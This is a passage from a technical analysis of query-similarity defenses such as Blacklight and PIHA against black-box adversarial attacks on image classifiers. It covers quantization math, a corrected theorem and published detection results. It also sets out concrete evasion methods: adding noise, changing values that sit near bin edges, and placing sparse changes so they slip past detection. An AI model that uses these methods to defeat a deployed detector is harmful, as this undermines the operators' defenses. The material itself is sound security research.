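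Not everyone thinks that the random offset is worth having. Li, Mitzenmacher and Shrivastava (2013), in *Coding for Random Projections*, drop it and round the weighted sums on a fixed grid of width w. They scale the lists so that each sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write ρ for the correlation between the sums of two lists. The collision probability is then

$$\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\;\int_{kw}^{(k+1)w}\Big[\Phi\Big(\frac{(k+1)w-\rho s}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\Big)-\Phi\Big(\frac{kw-\rho s}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\Big)\Big]\,\phi(s)\,ds ,$$

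where φ is the height of the bell curve. For a first sum equal to s, the second is normal with mean ρs and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), and the bracket is the chance that it falls in the same bin. Each integral weights s by how often it occurs, and k runs over all the bins. This is an average over starting positions again, with their actual distribution in place of the uniform one.

Li, Mitzenmacher and Shrivastava found that a fixed grid estimated similarity more accurately than one with a random offset. With very wide bins and a random offset, the sums for even unrelated lists nearly always land in the same bin. On the fixed grid this happens only half the time, because the edge at zero always separates positive sums from negative ones. This argument against offsets does not carry over to a defense that rounds raw pixels. The random weights already scatter the sums over different positions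 in their bins, but nothing scatters pixel values, which come straight from the image.

### Where real pixels depart from the uniform assumption

The uniform formula is reliable if values vary smoothly over a range that is wide compared with a bin. *On the Capacity of the Discrete-Time Channel with Uniform Output Quantization* (2009) proves that the rounding error for normally distributed signals becomes uniform as the bin width approaches zero. The formula also works for fairly wide bins. If values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a bin, or 25 levels for q = 50, the density of positions within a bin stays within 1.5% of uniform. This agrees with the curves of Li, Mitzenmacher and Shrivastava, where a random offset makes a visible difference only if bins are wider than about two standard deviations. A random offset makes positions uniform for any input, as *Vector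 Quantization with Error Uniformly Distributed over an Arbitrary Set* (2023) shows for a general class of grids. Without an offset, real images depart from the assumption of uniform positions in several ways.

Many services accept only whole grey levels, so an attacker has to round the noisy values before sending them. Rounding erases most of the weakest noise. At β = 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of a grey level, the noise changes a pixel only 5% of the time, and then by one level, so the crossing probability for q = 50 falls from 0.41% to 0.10%. At β = 2.55 levels, rounding makes almost no difference. Rounding also puts the effective edge halfway between two levels, at 49.5 for instance, so no pixel value lies exactly on an edge and the crossing probability never quite reaches one half.

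Software clips noisy grey levels to the range from 0 to 255. On a grid without an offset, black lies at the bottom edge of its bin. Clipping stops it from moving down, and at β = 5 it would have to rise 50 levels, or ten standard deviations, to change bins. It is therefore less likely to cross than a value at the centre of a bin, although the edge formula predicts that it crosses half the time. White, whose bin is short, crosses 14% of the time at β = 5 when levels are whole numbers. A random offset would even out the two cases, but black and white pixels would still cross only about half as often as others, because clipping removes half of the noise.

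Pixels at the two ends of the scale are common enough for this to matter. The image-generation paper *PixelCNN++* (2017) reports that the value 255 is much more frequent in CIFAR-10 than the values next to it.

Nearly every pixel in MNIST is close to black or white. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studied how this affects bit-depth reduction, a defense that rounds the classifier's own input. Like quantization in similar-query detection, it depends on whether pixels stay in their bins. Rounding every MNIST pixel to pure black or pure white left the classifier 98.8% accurate. When an attacker who knew the model's weights could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier was still right on 75.4% of images, compared with none without rounding. The bin edge was at 0.5, so a change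 of 0.3 could not move a black or white pixel across it.

The same treatment failed on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values do not form such separate groups. Quantizing to two levels cut accuracy from 95.0% to 38.3%. Eight levels kept it at 83.7%, but accuracy fell to 9.1% under an attack that could change each pixel by at most 2 grey levels. With eight levels, about 11% of all grey levels lie within 2 of a bin edge. An attacker who knows where the edges are can push all of these values across, whereas changes of the same size in a random direction would move only about 5% of all grey levels across.

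Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which causes false matches and also affects crossings into other bins. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025), which builds this similarity into the noise of an image generator, finds that the correlation is highest for immediate neighbours and falls with distance. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes a model by Ruderman in which the correlation is nearly uniform within an object and zero between different objects.

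Correlation between neighbouring pixels does not change the average over a large and varied collection of images, but pixels in one patch tend to have similar positions in the bin, and so similar chances of changing code. At β = 5 and q = 50, a pixel in a smooth wall at grey level 125 almost never changes code, while one in an equally smooth wall at 149 does so 42% of the time. The difference is smaller in textured patches. If the grey levels in a patch follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 15% of its pixels change code when the mean lies on a bin edge and about 2% when it lies at the centre of a bin. The uniform formula gives 8% for both patches, so it is a poor guide for a defense that needs many neighbouring codes to agree.

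## Why an exact match of a whole image almost never survives noise

The simplest way to use the codes would be to hash an image's entire list of bin numbers and look up that single hash. A perturbed copy would then match its original only if every pixel value stayed in its bin. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise could break the match by moving any one of 3,072 values, three for each of the 1,024 pixels, into a different bin.

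Let d be the number of values and p the chance that noise moves one of them into another bin. If the values cross independently, all of them stay put with probability (1 − p)^d. For uniform positions and noise that is weak compared with the bin width, p is about 0.80 β/q, which gives

$$P(\text{match})\approx\Big(1-0.80\,\frac{\beta}{q}\Big)^{d}.$$

When q = 50 and β = 2.5 grey levels, few people would notice the noise, but each value changes code 4.0% of the time. On average, about 123 of the 3,072 codes change, and the chance that none of them changes is about 5 × 10^−55.

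Yet 96% of the codes still agree, compared with about 19% for two unrelated pictures with evenly spread, independent grey levels. Comparing the two lists of codes directly would immediately show the resemblance, but comparing their hashes would not, because changing a single code alters the hash as completely as changing 3,000.

The table gives the match probability for d = 3,072 and q = 50. The last column applies if every value starts at the centre of its bin.

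| β in grey levels | Codes that change on average, uniform positions | Chance of a match, uniform positions | Chance of a match, all values centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 61% | practically 100% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.7% | practically 100% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 2 × 10^−11 | practically 100% |
| 2.5 | 123 | 5 × 10^−55 | practically 100% |
| 5 | 245 | 10^−111 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 490 | 10^−232 | 2 × 10^−17 |

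If all values are centred, noise of 2.5 levels has about a 5 in 10^20 chance of evading the match, and the match probability doesn't fall to one half until β = 6.8 levels. If the values' positions are uniform, it falls to one half at β = 0.014 levels, which is nearly 500 times less noise.

For uniform positions, the noise that breaks half of all matches is

$$\beta_{1/2}\approx 0.87\,\frac{q}{d}.$$

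Doubling the number of pixel values halves the noise that the match can tolerate. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, and noise of just 0.0003 grey levels can prevent a match. Wider bins cannot make up for this. Under the formula, a noisy CIFAR-10 copy with β = 2.5 would need bins nearly 9,000 levels wide to have an even chance of matching, but the whole scale has only 256 levels.

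### How much depends on independence

The attacker draws the noise separately for each value, so for a given image, whether one value crosses into another bin is independent of whether the others do. The probability of an exact match is therefore the product of 1 − p(a) over all the image's values, where a is a value's distance from the lower edge of its bin and p(a) is the probability that the noise moves it into another bin. The positions of neighbouring pixels in their bins are correlated, but this affects the probability only through the number of values near an edge.

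A value within one β of an edge crosses it at least 16% of the time. If just 30 of the picture's 3,072 values are that close, the match survives less than 0.6% of the time, regardless of the others. With β = 2.5 and values spread uniformly between edges, about 307 would be that close.

The 5 × 10^−55 figure is an average over all the ways values might lie in their bins, and most of it comes from rare arrangements with few values near an edge. A typical arrangement gives about 10^−64, but the difference doesn't matter to a defender because both are effectively zero.

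Very plain pictures can be exceptions. The last column of the table applies to the smooth wall at grey level 125, but the one at 149 would almost never match a noisy copy. Blacklight's secret offsets scatter even a blank wall's pixels over different positions in their bins, which removes this dependence on brightness and makes the product formula more accurate.

A stateful defense compares each query with every stored query, so a noisy copy might match another noisy copy, but this adds almost nothing to the chance of detection. Two independent copies differ more from each other than from the original, and for β = 2.5 they match with a probability of about 3 × 10^−78. An attack with 11,550 queries, the median for Ilyas and colleagues, contains about 67 million pairs. Even if all of them were pairs of noisy copies of one image, the expected number of matches would be about 2 × 10^−70. The attack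 also moves its starting image at each step, which makes matches even rarer.

Whole-image matching catches noisy copies only when the noise is very weak. At β = 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1, a noisy copy matches its original about 5% of the time if the service accepts only whole grey levels, but only 4 times in a million if it accepts fractional ones. In the whole-level case, if the original is in the store, the operator would probably notice the attack within a few dozen queries, but the classifier would still answer about 95% of them.

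### Changing a few values by one grey level

An attacker doesn't need to add noise to the whole picture. Suppose that a service accepts only whole grey levels, and the attacker picks some pixel values at random and changes each by one level. With q = 50, a change of one level moves a value into another bin 2% of the time. If the attacker changes m values, the evasion probability is

$$1-0.98^{m}.$$

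If the attacker changes m = 35 values (about 1% of the numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture) by the smallest possible amount, the copy evades the match with probability 51%. Changing 114 values raises the probability to 90%, and changing 228 raises it to 99%.

Ordinary attacks use much larger perturbations than this. But even if an attack moved all 3,072 values by only one level, about 61 codes would change, and the chance of an exact match would be 10^−27, although Li and colleagues counted on rounding to cancel very small changes to every pixel. The attacker would evade a whole-image match without trying to, or even knowing that the defense existed.

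An attacker who knows the grid can change the code by raising any one of about 61 values in the picture by a single level, because those values lie on the top level of their bins. Secret offsets hide which values these are, but the attacker can still change one pixel value by 50 levels, up or down, which moves it into another bin wherever the edges lie. A change that size in one colour of one pixel is hard to see in a photograph.

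Handwritten digits are harder to disguise with single-level changes. Most MNIST pixels are pure black, and on a grid without offsets, a pixel raised from 0 to 1 stays in the bottom bin. If all 35 changes fell on the black background, none would alter the code. The attacker would have to find a grey pixel near an edge or make a larger change.

Although a whole-image match fails easily, it raises few false alarms. If two pictures had independent values spread evenly over the scale, the chance that all 3,072 codes agreed would be less than 10^−2000. Real pictures are less varied, but a false match still requires two images that agree almost everywhere, such as two blank frames.

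### The toy model

Hooda and colleagues use a toy model of whole-image matching to study the trade-off between detection and false positives. An image is a list of d numbers, and the feature extractor rounds each to the nearest whole number. The bins therefore have width 1 and are centred on the whole numbers. Lengths are in units of the bin width, so β = 0.05 in the model corresponds to 2.5 grey levels when q = 50.

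The values in natural images cluster around the centres of bins, with normally distributed deviations of standard deviation σ. The attacker adds independent normal noise of scale β to each value. The defense detects the attack query if the noisy copy has the same code as the original in all d places.

The detection rate is calculated with each original value exactly at the centre of its bin. The centre formula then gives a probability of 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) that a value leaves its bin, so it stays with probability 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1.

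Hooda and colleagues treat the false positive rate as the chance that a natural image leaves its own bin. Since one crossing is enough to change the code of the image, this chance is

$$1-\Big[2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{0.5}{\sigma}\Big)-1\Big]^{d}.$$

Their Theorem 3.1 is an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false positive rate. The limit contains the term (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d as the chance that noise carries the image out of its bin. If the defense makes no false positives, the printed limit is

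$$\alpha^{\text{det}}\le 1-\Big[2-2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\Big)\Big]^{d},$$

where α^det is the detection rate.

### An error in the exponent

The image's code changes as soon as one of its d values crosses a quantization boundary. The last step is wrong because raising the crossing probability of one value to the power d gives the chance that all d values cross.

Suppose an image has two values, and noise moves each across a quantization boundary independently with probability 10%. Both stay in their bins with probability 81%, exactly one crosses with probability 18%, and both cross with probability 1%. One crossing is enough to break the exact match, so the attacker evades it 19% of the time. Squaring the crossing probability gives only the 1% chance that both values cross.

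The evasion probability should be 1 minus the chance that every value stays, so the term in the theorem should read

$$1-\Big[2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\Big)-1\Big]^{d}.$$

With no false positives, the corrected limit is

$$\alpha^{\text{det}}\le\Big[2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\Big)-1\Big]^{d}.$$

When β = 0.25, which is 12.5 grey levels for q = 50, a single value crosses a bin boundary 4.6% of the time. At that rate, the two limits compare as follows.

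| Number of values d | Printed limit on detection | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 100% minus 4 × 10^−12 percentage points | 62.8% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 0.95% |
| 3,072 | practically 100% | 7 × 10^−61 % |

The printed formula is correct for a single value, but under it an exact match becomes more likely as images get larger. The match actually becomes less likely, because each extra value is another chance for it to fail.

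The correction doesn't change the direction of the paper's main conclusion. Both limits fall as β grows, so larger perturbations make detection harder in this model. But the size of the effect is very different. At d = 10 and β = 0.25, the printed limit allows a practically perfect defense, while the corrected one means that at least 37% of noisy copies fail to match the original. The correction matters little for weak noise. At β = 0.05 and d = 3,072, the corrected limit is still within 10^−19 of 1, because values at the centre of a bin almost never leave it.

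This correction is an independent calculation from the model's definitions, not a published erratum, and no later version of the theorem seems to have appeared. Hooda and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Hooda and Mangaokar, two of the coauthors, have since completed doctoral theses that cover attacks against stateful defenses. Hooda's *Robustness of Multi-Component Machine Learning Systems* (2025) has a chapter on these attacks but none on the toy model. The abstract of Mangaokar's *Evaluating and Designing Defenses against Input Perturbation Attacks on Black-Box Machine-Learning Models* (2025) does not mention the theorems. In 2024, Wang and colleagues applied the same normal distributions for images and noise to a learned encoder. They defined the detection rate directly as the probability that two embeddings are similar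 enough, so the faulty exponent does not arise.

### Why the corrected limit still favours the defender

The corrected limit assumes that every value of the original image lies at the centre of its bin, where noise is least likely to move it into another bin. If the values are instead distributed uniformly within their bins, the chance of a match falls from 63% to 11% for β = 0.25 and d = 10.

Natural images in the model also deviate from the centres, by σ. The probability that a natural image matches its noisy copy is therefore lower than the limiting value, and is close to it only if σ is close to zero.

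The noise also pushes each value up or down without regard to the edges of the quantization bins, whereas an attacker who knows the grid can push a value across an edge deliberately. The limit does not apply to this attacker, because changing one value this way always avoids an exact match, however small the average perturbation.

The limit can understate detection because it counts only matches with the original, while the store also fills up with noisy copies. With ten values and β = 0.25, a copy that leaves the original's bin usually does so in a single value, and there are only 20 ways to do that. After a few hundred queries from the same starting image, most of the 20 neighbouring bins hold a stored copy. The detection rate could then rise from 63% towards 93%, the chance that at most one value crosses. This rise depends on the small number of values. For a CIFAR-10 picture with uniform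 positions and β = 2.5, about 123 codes change at once, and two copies practically never change in the same way.

### What the model leaves out about bin width

An image that leaves its bin causes a false alarm only if it lands in a bin that another stored image occupies, but the model counts every departure as a false positive. A square bin in two dimensions has eight neighbours, while a bin in 3,072 dimensions has about 10^1466, and a store of a million images can occupy at most a million of them. If σ is 0.15 of a bin width, a natural image with 3,072 values would leave its bin 93% of the time, and the model would count a false positive each time. In a real store, nearly all of these images would land in empty bins and cause no alarm.

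In practice, a false alarm occurs when two benign images share a code, usually because both have stayed in the same bin. Wang and colleagues accordingly define the false positive rate as the probability that two benign queries are too similar. In the surveillance camera stills that Lee and colleagues describe, for example, two consecutive frames of an empty corridor could stay in the same bin and so have the same code throughout. The operator would get a false alarm, but the toy model would count this as correct behaviour.

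This definition becomes a serious problem if the model is used to choose a bin width. The published version fixes the width at 1. With a general width q, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{detection limit}=\Big[2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{q}{2\beta}\Big)-1\Big]^{d},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=1-\Big[2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{q}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big]^{d}.$$

As q grows, the detection limit rises towards 1 and the false positive rate falls towards 0. The best choice would then be an infinitely wide bin, which would give every image the same code, so the defense would flag every query after the first.

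Wider bins produce more false matches between unrelated images, as in Li and colleagues' tests of Blacklight. A useful model of the bin width would have to include the chance that two different natural images share a code, which depends on how much real images resemble one another. The single parameter σ describes only the spread around one centre, so it does not contain this information.

### A limit for other feature extractors

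Theorem 3.2 replaces the quantizer with a more general feature extractor H. It assumes that the distance between the features of two images is at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the images, where K_L and K_U are the Lipschitz constants introduced earlier. The defense now flags a query if its features lie within a threshold τ of stored ones, so an exact match is no longer necessary.

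The theorem's limit on the detection rate rises with K_U/K_L, and a limit of this kind follows from looking at each constant in turn. If the defense detects a noisy copy x + δ, the two sets of features are at most τ apart. They are also at least K_L‖δ‖ apart, so the noise can have a length of at most τ/K_L. The detection rate is therefore no higher than the chance that the noise is this short:

$$\alpha^{\text{det}}\le P\big(\lVert\delta\rVert\le\tau/K_L\big).$$

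The upper constant gives a minimum for the false positive rate α^fp. Two natural images that are at most τ/K_U apart must have features within τ of each other, so the defense always flags such a pair:

$$\alpha^{\text{fp}}\ge P\big(\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\tau/K_U\big).$$

A defender who wants few false positives must keep τ low, and this limits how long the noise can be before detection fails.

For normal images and noise, both probabilities have a known form. Let F_d(r) be the chance that a list of d independent normal numbers, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has a length of at most r. The noise is β times such a list. If natural images have a common mean and a standard deviation of σ in each value, the difference between two of them is √2 σ times such a list. Eliminating τ gives

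$$\alpha^{\text{det}}\le F_d\!\left(\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\beta}\cdot F_d^{-1}\big(\alpha^{\text{fp}}\big)\right).$$

The fraction √2 σ/β is the typical distance between two natural images divided by the typical length of the noise. The limit is lowest when K_U = K_L. This is the case for plain pixel distance, where the features are the pixel values and the inequality becomes an equality.

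In many dimensions, the limit on detection falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero over a small range of noise lengths, because random lists of numbers all have almost the same length. For d = 3,072, that length is about 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Suppose that K_U = K_L and that the defense wrongly matches 0.1% of pairs of natural images. The limit is then 99.97% if the noise is 0.92 times as long as the typical distance between natural images, 52% if it is 0.96 times as long, and 0.1% if the two lengths are equal.

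A real service would need a much lower rate of false matches per pair, because it compares each new query with every stored image. With a million stored images, a false positive rate of 0.1% per query means about one false match in a billion pairs. At that rate, the limit falls below 99.9% when the noise reaches about 0.89 of the typical distance, instead of about 0.92. The noise must still be almost as long as the distance between two unrelated pictures before the theorem rules anything out, and longer if K_U exceeds K_L.

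Attack queries are normally much closer together. At the lowest ratio Li and colleagues measured, consecutive queries were 20 times closer than random benign pairs, and even then the theorem's limit on the detection rate is indistinguishable from 100%.

The assumption about natural images matters here. If they really followed one normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, nearly all pairs would be about equally far apart and close pairs would hardly exist. Camera stills and other near-copies break this pattern. The argument can do without the normal distribution by using r, the distance below which a share α^fp of benign pairs lie. The limit then becomes

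$$\alpha^{\text{det}}\le P\Big(\lVert\delta\rVert\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\,r\Big).$$

On a service with many near-copies, r may be small enough for the limit to matter at ordinary noise levels. With plain pixel distance, noise larger than the difference between two near-copies would then escape detection at the chosen false positive rate.

None of this applies to a quantizer, which violates both Lipschitz bounds. Losing the lower bound matters more, because when K_L is 0, a match no longer limits the noise to a multiple of τ, so detection no longer implies that the noise is short.

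A weaker lower bound does hold. Two values whose codes differ by k are less than (|k| + 1)q apart. Combining this over all d values gives

$$\lVert Q(x)-Q(y)\rVert\ge\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert}{q}-\sqrt d .$$

Noise of scale β has a length of about β√d, so the right-hand side is about √d(β/q − 1), which is positive only if β is larger than the bin width q. For Blacklight's default bins, that means noise of more than 50 grey levels, which would be plainly visible. At β = 2.5, the inequality allows every noisy copy to match, but if pixel values are uniformly distributed within their bins, a whole-image match would detect about 5 in 10^55 copies.

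## How Blacklight and PIHA match parts of an image

Weak noise prevents an exact match of the whole image but leaves most of its quantized values unchanged. Blacklight therefore hashes many short segments of the image and counts how many of the hashes also appear in an earlier query. PIHA first reduces the noise by summing pixel values over blocks.

### Blacklight step by step

Blacklight first applies the rounding described earlier, in bins 50 levels wide. It then joins the rows of the picture end to end, so a CIFAR-10 picture becomes a line of 3,072 codes. A window of w = 20 codes slides along this line one place at a time. The first window holds codes 1 to 20, the second codes 2 to 21, and so on, giving 3,053 windows. If the file stores the red, green and blue values of each pixel side by side, a window covers not quite seven pixels. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues use w = 50, which gives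 150,479 windows per picture.

Blacklight hashes each window with SHA-3, a standard cryptographic hash function, after adding a secret random value called a salt. Storing every hash would take about 98 kilobytes for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly 5 megabytes for an ImageNet one. Blacklight therefore sorts the hashes as numbers and keeps only the top 50, which take up 1.6 kilobytes and form the query's fingerprint.

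Sorting the hashes makes Blacklight pick the same windows each time it sees the same picture, so two identical pictures have all 50 hashes in common. If it drew 50 of the 3,053 windows at random for each query, they would have fewer than one in common on average. Programs that detect plagiarised text or duplicate files use similar fingerprints, and Li and colleagues adapted the method to images by adding the rounding step.

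Blacklight looks up each of a new query's 50 hashes in a table that lists the earlier queries containing that hash. It counts how many hashes each earlier query shares with the new one and flags the new query if any count exceeds 25.

The row of eight pixels used earlier shows what the windows achieve. Raising its second pixel from 49 to 50 broke the match for the row as a whole. With windows of three codes, each row has six windows:

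| Window | Original | Copy with one change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 |
| 6 | 3, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |

Only the first two windows contain the changed pixel, so the other four still match. A fifth match occurs by chance, because the copy's first window equals the original's second. Each window must still match exactly, since one changed code gives it a completely different hash. But the defense now compares windows instead of whole images, so it can tolerate some windows failing to match.

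### The two secrets

The salt in the hash prevents attackers from computing the hashes themselves and learning which windows end up in the fingerprint. It doesn't hide the grid or protect a match. A pixel value that crosses a bin edge changes the window's hash regardless of the salt.

The second secret is the random offset that Blacklight adds to each pixel value before rounding. It hides the bin edges but not the distance between them. The offset has to stay the same at least until the operator clears the store, or a repeated picture would not match its earlier query. It doesn't make crossings rarer, because every picture then has the crossing probability for uniform positions, about 0.80 β/q.

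The offsets also make it harder to match a picture with a shifted copy. A hash doesn't record where its window was, so on a plain grid the two could have many hashes in common. But when every position has its own offset, a grey level that moves gets a new offset, and its old and new codes agree only about 19% of the time. A stretch of 20 codes then has practically no chance of matching after the shift. Smooth pictures still match after a small shift, because each position receives nearly the same grey level as before.

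### How many hashes survive noise

Let p be the probability that noise moves one value into another bin. A window keeps its hash only if all w of its values stay in their bins, which happens with probability (1 − p)^w. Since hashes are effectively random numbers, the top 50 come from a random sample of the windows. The expected number of hashes that a noisy copy shares with its original is therefore

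$$E=50\,(1-p)^{w}.$$

At β = 2.55 grey levels, or 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, p is 4.1%. With w = 20, about 44% of windows are unchanged, so the copy shares about 22 hashes with the original. With w = 50, about 13% are unchanged and the copy shares about 6.

| β in grey levels | Chance p that a value changes code | Shared hashes, w = 20 | Shared hashes, w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 46 | 41 |
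| 0.5 | 0.8% | 43 | 33 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 36 | 22 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 26 | 10 |
| 2.55 | 4.1% | 22 | 6 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 9 | 0.8 |

The expected number falls to 25, half of the fingerprint, at β = 2.1 levels for w = 20 and at β = 0.9 levels for w = 50. For weak noise, the half-match point is approximately

$$\beta_{1/2}\approx 0.87\,\frac{q}{w}.$$

This is the formula for whole-image matching with the window length in place of the number of pixel values. Matching windows instead of whole images therefore tolerates about 150 times as much noise on CIFAR-10 and about 3,000 times as much on ImageNet. Li and colleagues' claim that small changes to an image are highly unlikely to affect its fingerprint is true for noise of a quarter of a level, but noise of 2.55 levels, which is still hard to see, replaces more than half of the hashes.

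The formula assumes that the attacker draws the noise independently for each value, that the service accepts fractional grey levels, and that values are spread evenly and independently over their bins. It also ignores that a surviving hash drops out of the copy's fingerprint, which holds only the top 50 hashes, if enough new hashes rank above it. This lowers the average by about 1.4 near the half-match point.

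The short bin at the end of Blacklight's scale requires a larger correction. Taken literally, the published rounding formula places six bin edges on a circle of 255 levels, where an endless 50-level grid would average 5.1. Weak noise therefore pushes values across an edge about 18% more often. The expected numbers at β = 2.55 fall from 22 to 19 and from 6 to 4, and the half-match points fall to about 1.8 and 0.7 levels.

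Smooth pictures on a grid without offsets depart from the formula in the other direction, with more shared hashes than it predicts. In a flat window, all values lie at the same position in their bins, so either all of them are at risk of crossing a bin edge or all are fairly safe. If the grey levels of such windows are spread evenly, the average number of shared hashes at β = 2.55 is about 40 for w = 20 and 39 for w = 50. With random offsets, every window contains some values near an edge, and the averages drop to those of the formula. The offsets therefore make untargeted noise more effective on smooth pictures, although they make it harder to aim a perturbation at the bin edges.

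The match is also weaker if the store contains only other noisy copies. Two independent copies at β = 2.55 share about 15 hashes for w = 20 and about 3 for w = 50.

### Why the count varies

Adjacent windows share all but one of their positions. Changing one code therefore changes up to w hashes, and the unchanged windows come in long runs. If the 50 windows in a fingerprint changed independently, the number of shared hashes at the half-match point would have a standard deviation of 3.5.

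Overlap raises the standard deviation only slightly on CIFAR-10, to about 4, because the chosen windows are on average 61 places apart and seldom overlap. An image the size of an MNIST digit has only 735 windows of 50 codes. The chosen ones are about 15 places apart, so most overlap their neighbours, and the standard deviation is about 7 under the same assumptions.

Because of this variation, Blacklight can still flag a noisy copy when the expected number is below the threshold. For β = 2.55 and w = 20, the simple formula implies that about one copy in six shares more than 25 hashes with the original. The corrections for competition and the short bin reduce this to a few in a hundred. Over thousands of queries, Blacklight would almost certainly flag some while the classifier answered most of the others. For w = 50, Blacklight would be extremely unlikely to flag a copy at this noise level.

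### Why the number and placement of changes matter

The fingerprint changes only when a value crosses into a different bin and gets a different code. A change of 1 level that crosses a bin edge therefore disrupts the match as much as a change of 100 levels.

The number of hashes a copy still shares with the original depends on where the changed codes are, because several can fall in the same window. Suppose 100 codes change in a CIFAR-10 picture, with w = 20. If they are consecutive, they change 119 of the 3,053 windows, and the copy still shares about 48 hashes with the original. If they are scattered at random, it shares about 26. If no two fall in the same window, they change 2,000 windows and leave about 17 shared hashes.

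The total size of a perturbation therefore doesn't reliably predict whether Blacklight will detect it. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, away from the border of the picture, contains 300 values. If they all change by 100 levels, anyone could see the perturbation, and its Euclidean size is 12 times that of noise of 2.55 levels over the whole picture. Yet it changes only 16% of the windows, so about 42 hashes still match, compared with 22 for the invisible noise. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' test of Sparse-RS, an attack that searches for a patch that fools the classifier, in which Blacklight flagged at least 97.6% of the attack's queries on every collection.

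Lee and colleagues confirmed that the placement of changes matters. They used a Boundary Attack that added sparse changes to its queries, and it evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings, even with a randomized salt.

### False matches between benign pictures

An earlier draft by Li and colleagues contains a proof of how often Blacklight flags a pair of pictures. Suppose that each picture has N window hashes and that D of them differ between the two. The probability of a flag is then at most

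$$\sum_{k=26}^{50}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}} .$$

This is the chance of getting more than 25 matching windows when drawing 50 of the N windows at random. It is an upper bound because it assumes that both fingerprints sample the shared hashes in the same way, without competition from the other hashes. Li and colleagues found that it closely matched the results of runs on CIFAR-10.

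The bound rises steeply as the share of matching windows passes one half. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is 99.8% if 70% of the windows match, 44% if half match, and 0.1% if 30% match. The same expression applies to attack and benign queries, so Blacklight separates them well if attack queries share far more than half of their windows with a stored query and benign queries share far fewer than half.

The proof doesn't establish whether benign queries have so little in common, so this has to be tested. In the published tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures set off an alarm. Li and colleagues also sent a million ImageNet training pictures to Blacklight without clearing its stored queries, and it flagged 0.37% of them. False alarms become more likely as the number of stored queries grows, because each new picture has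 more chances to resemble an old one.

Longer windows lower both the false match rate and the detection rate, as the formula for E implies. Li and colleagues observed both effects when they varied w. The window's step size had little effect on either rate.

### Detection results

The published paper tests Blacklight against eight attacks. Two are the score-based and label-only versions of the noise attack by Ilyas and colleagues. A third is the Boundary Attack. HSJA adds gradient estimates to it, and QEBA and Policy-Driven refine HSJA. The last two, ECO and SurFree, search without estimating gradients. Li and colleagues ran each attack from 1,000 starting images per dataset (500 for ImageNet) and stopped it at 100,000 queries. Most attacks could change an image by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured as either the largest change to any one value or the root-mean-square change across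 all values, depending on the attack.

| Attack | Queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Queries flagged, ImageNet | Success without Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Success without Blacklight, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise attack, scores | 98.3% | 99.4% | 100% | 99% |
| Noise attack, labels only | 98.7% | 98.2% | 89% | 20% |
| ECO | 99.4% | 99.6% | 89% | 93% |
| Boundary Attack | 64.4% | 95.1% | 95% | 74% |
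| HSJA | 97.1% | 98.7% | 100% | 99% |
| QEBA | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99% | 100% |
| SurFree | 96.8% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Policy-Driven | 97.3% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded. For every attack except the Boundary Attack, the first flag came after an average of 2 to 8 queries. On MNIST, the label-only noise attack succeeded in only 1% of runs without the defense, so its failure against Blacklight is weak evidence that the defense works. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence because every attack there succeeded at least 89% of the time without the defense.

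With w = 50, independent noise of more than about 0.9 levels should break most matches, yet Blacklight flagged at least 95% of the attacks' queries on ImageNet. Most queries must therefore have differed from a stored one by less than this, or in only part of the image. The label-only noise attack in the 2019 experiments by Chen and colleagues used noise of a quarter of a level by default, and the formula predicts 41 shared hashes for noise of that size.

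The Boundary Attack is unusual because it failed every time despite apparently getting enough answers. If Blacklight answers 36% of its queries on CIFAR-10, an attacker gets about 36,000 answers from 100,000 submissions, while the undefended attack needs only about 6,100 on average. Runs of a million queries also failed. A likely reason is that Blacklight answered the early queries but flagged the late, fine adjustments that the attack needs to finish. The attack's steps shrink as it approaches the original image, so its late queries are closer together and easier to flag. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the delay in detection to the attack's slow approach.

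Results for text were similar. Blacklight flagged at least 99.7% of queries from three attacks on a film review classifier, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

### Attackers who adapt to Blacklight

Li and colleagues then tested attackers who try to make their queries less alike. In one test, they added Gaussian noise to every query on CIFAR-10, with 20 runs per setting. Blacklight detected every run that would have succeeded without the defense. However, a single flag was enough to count a run as detected, so this result is weaker than it looks.

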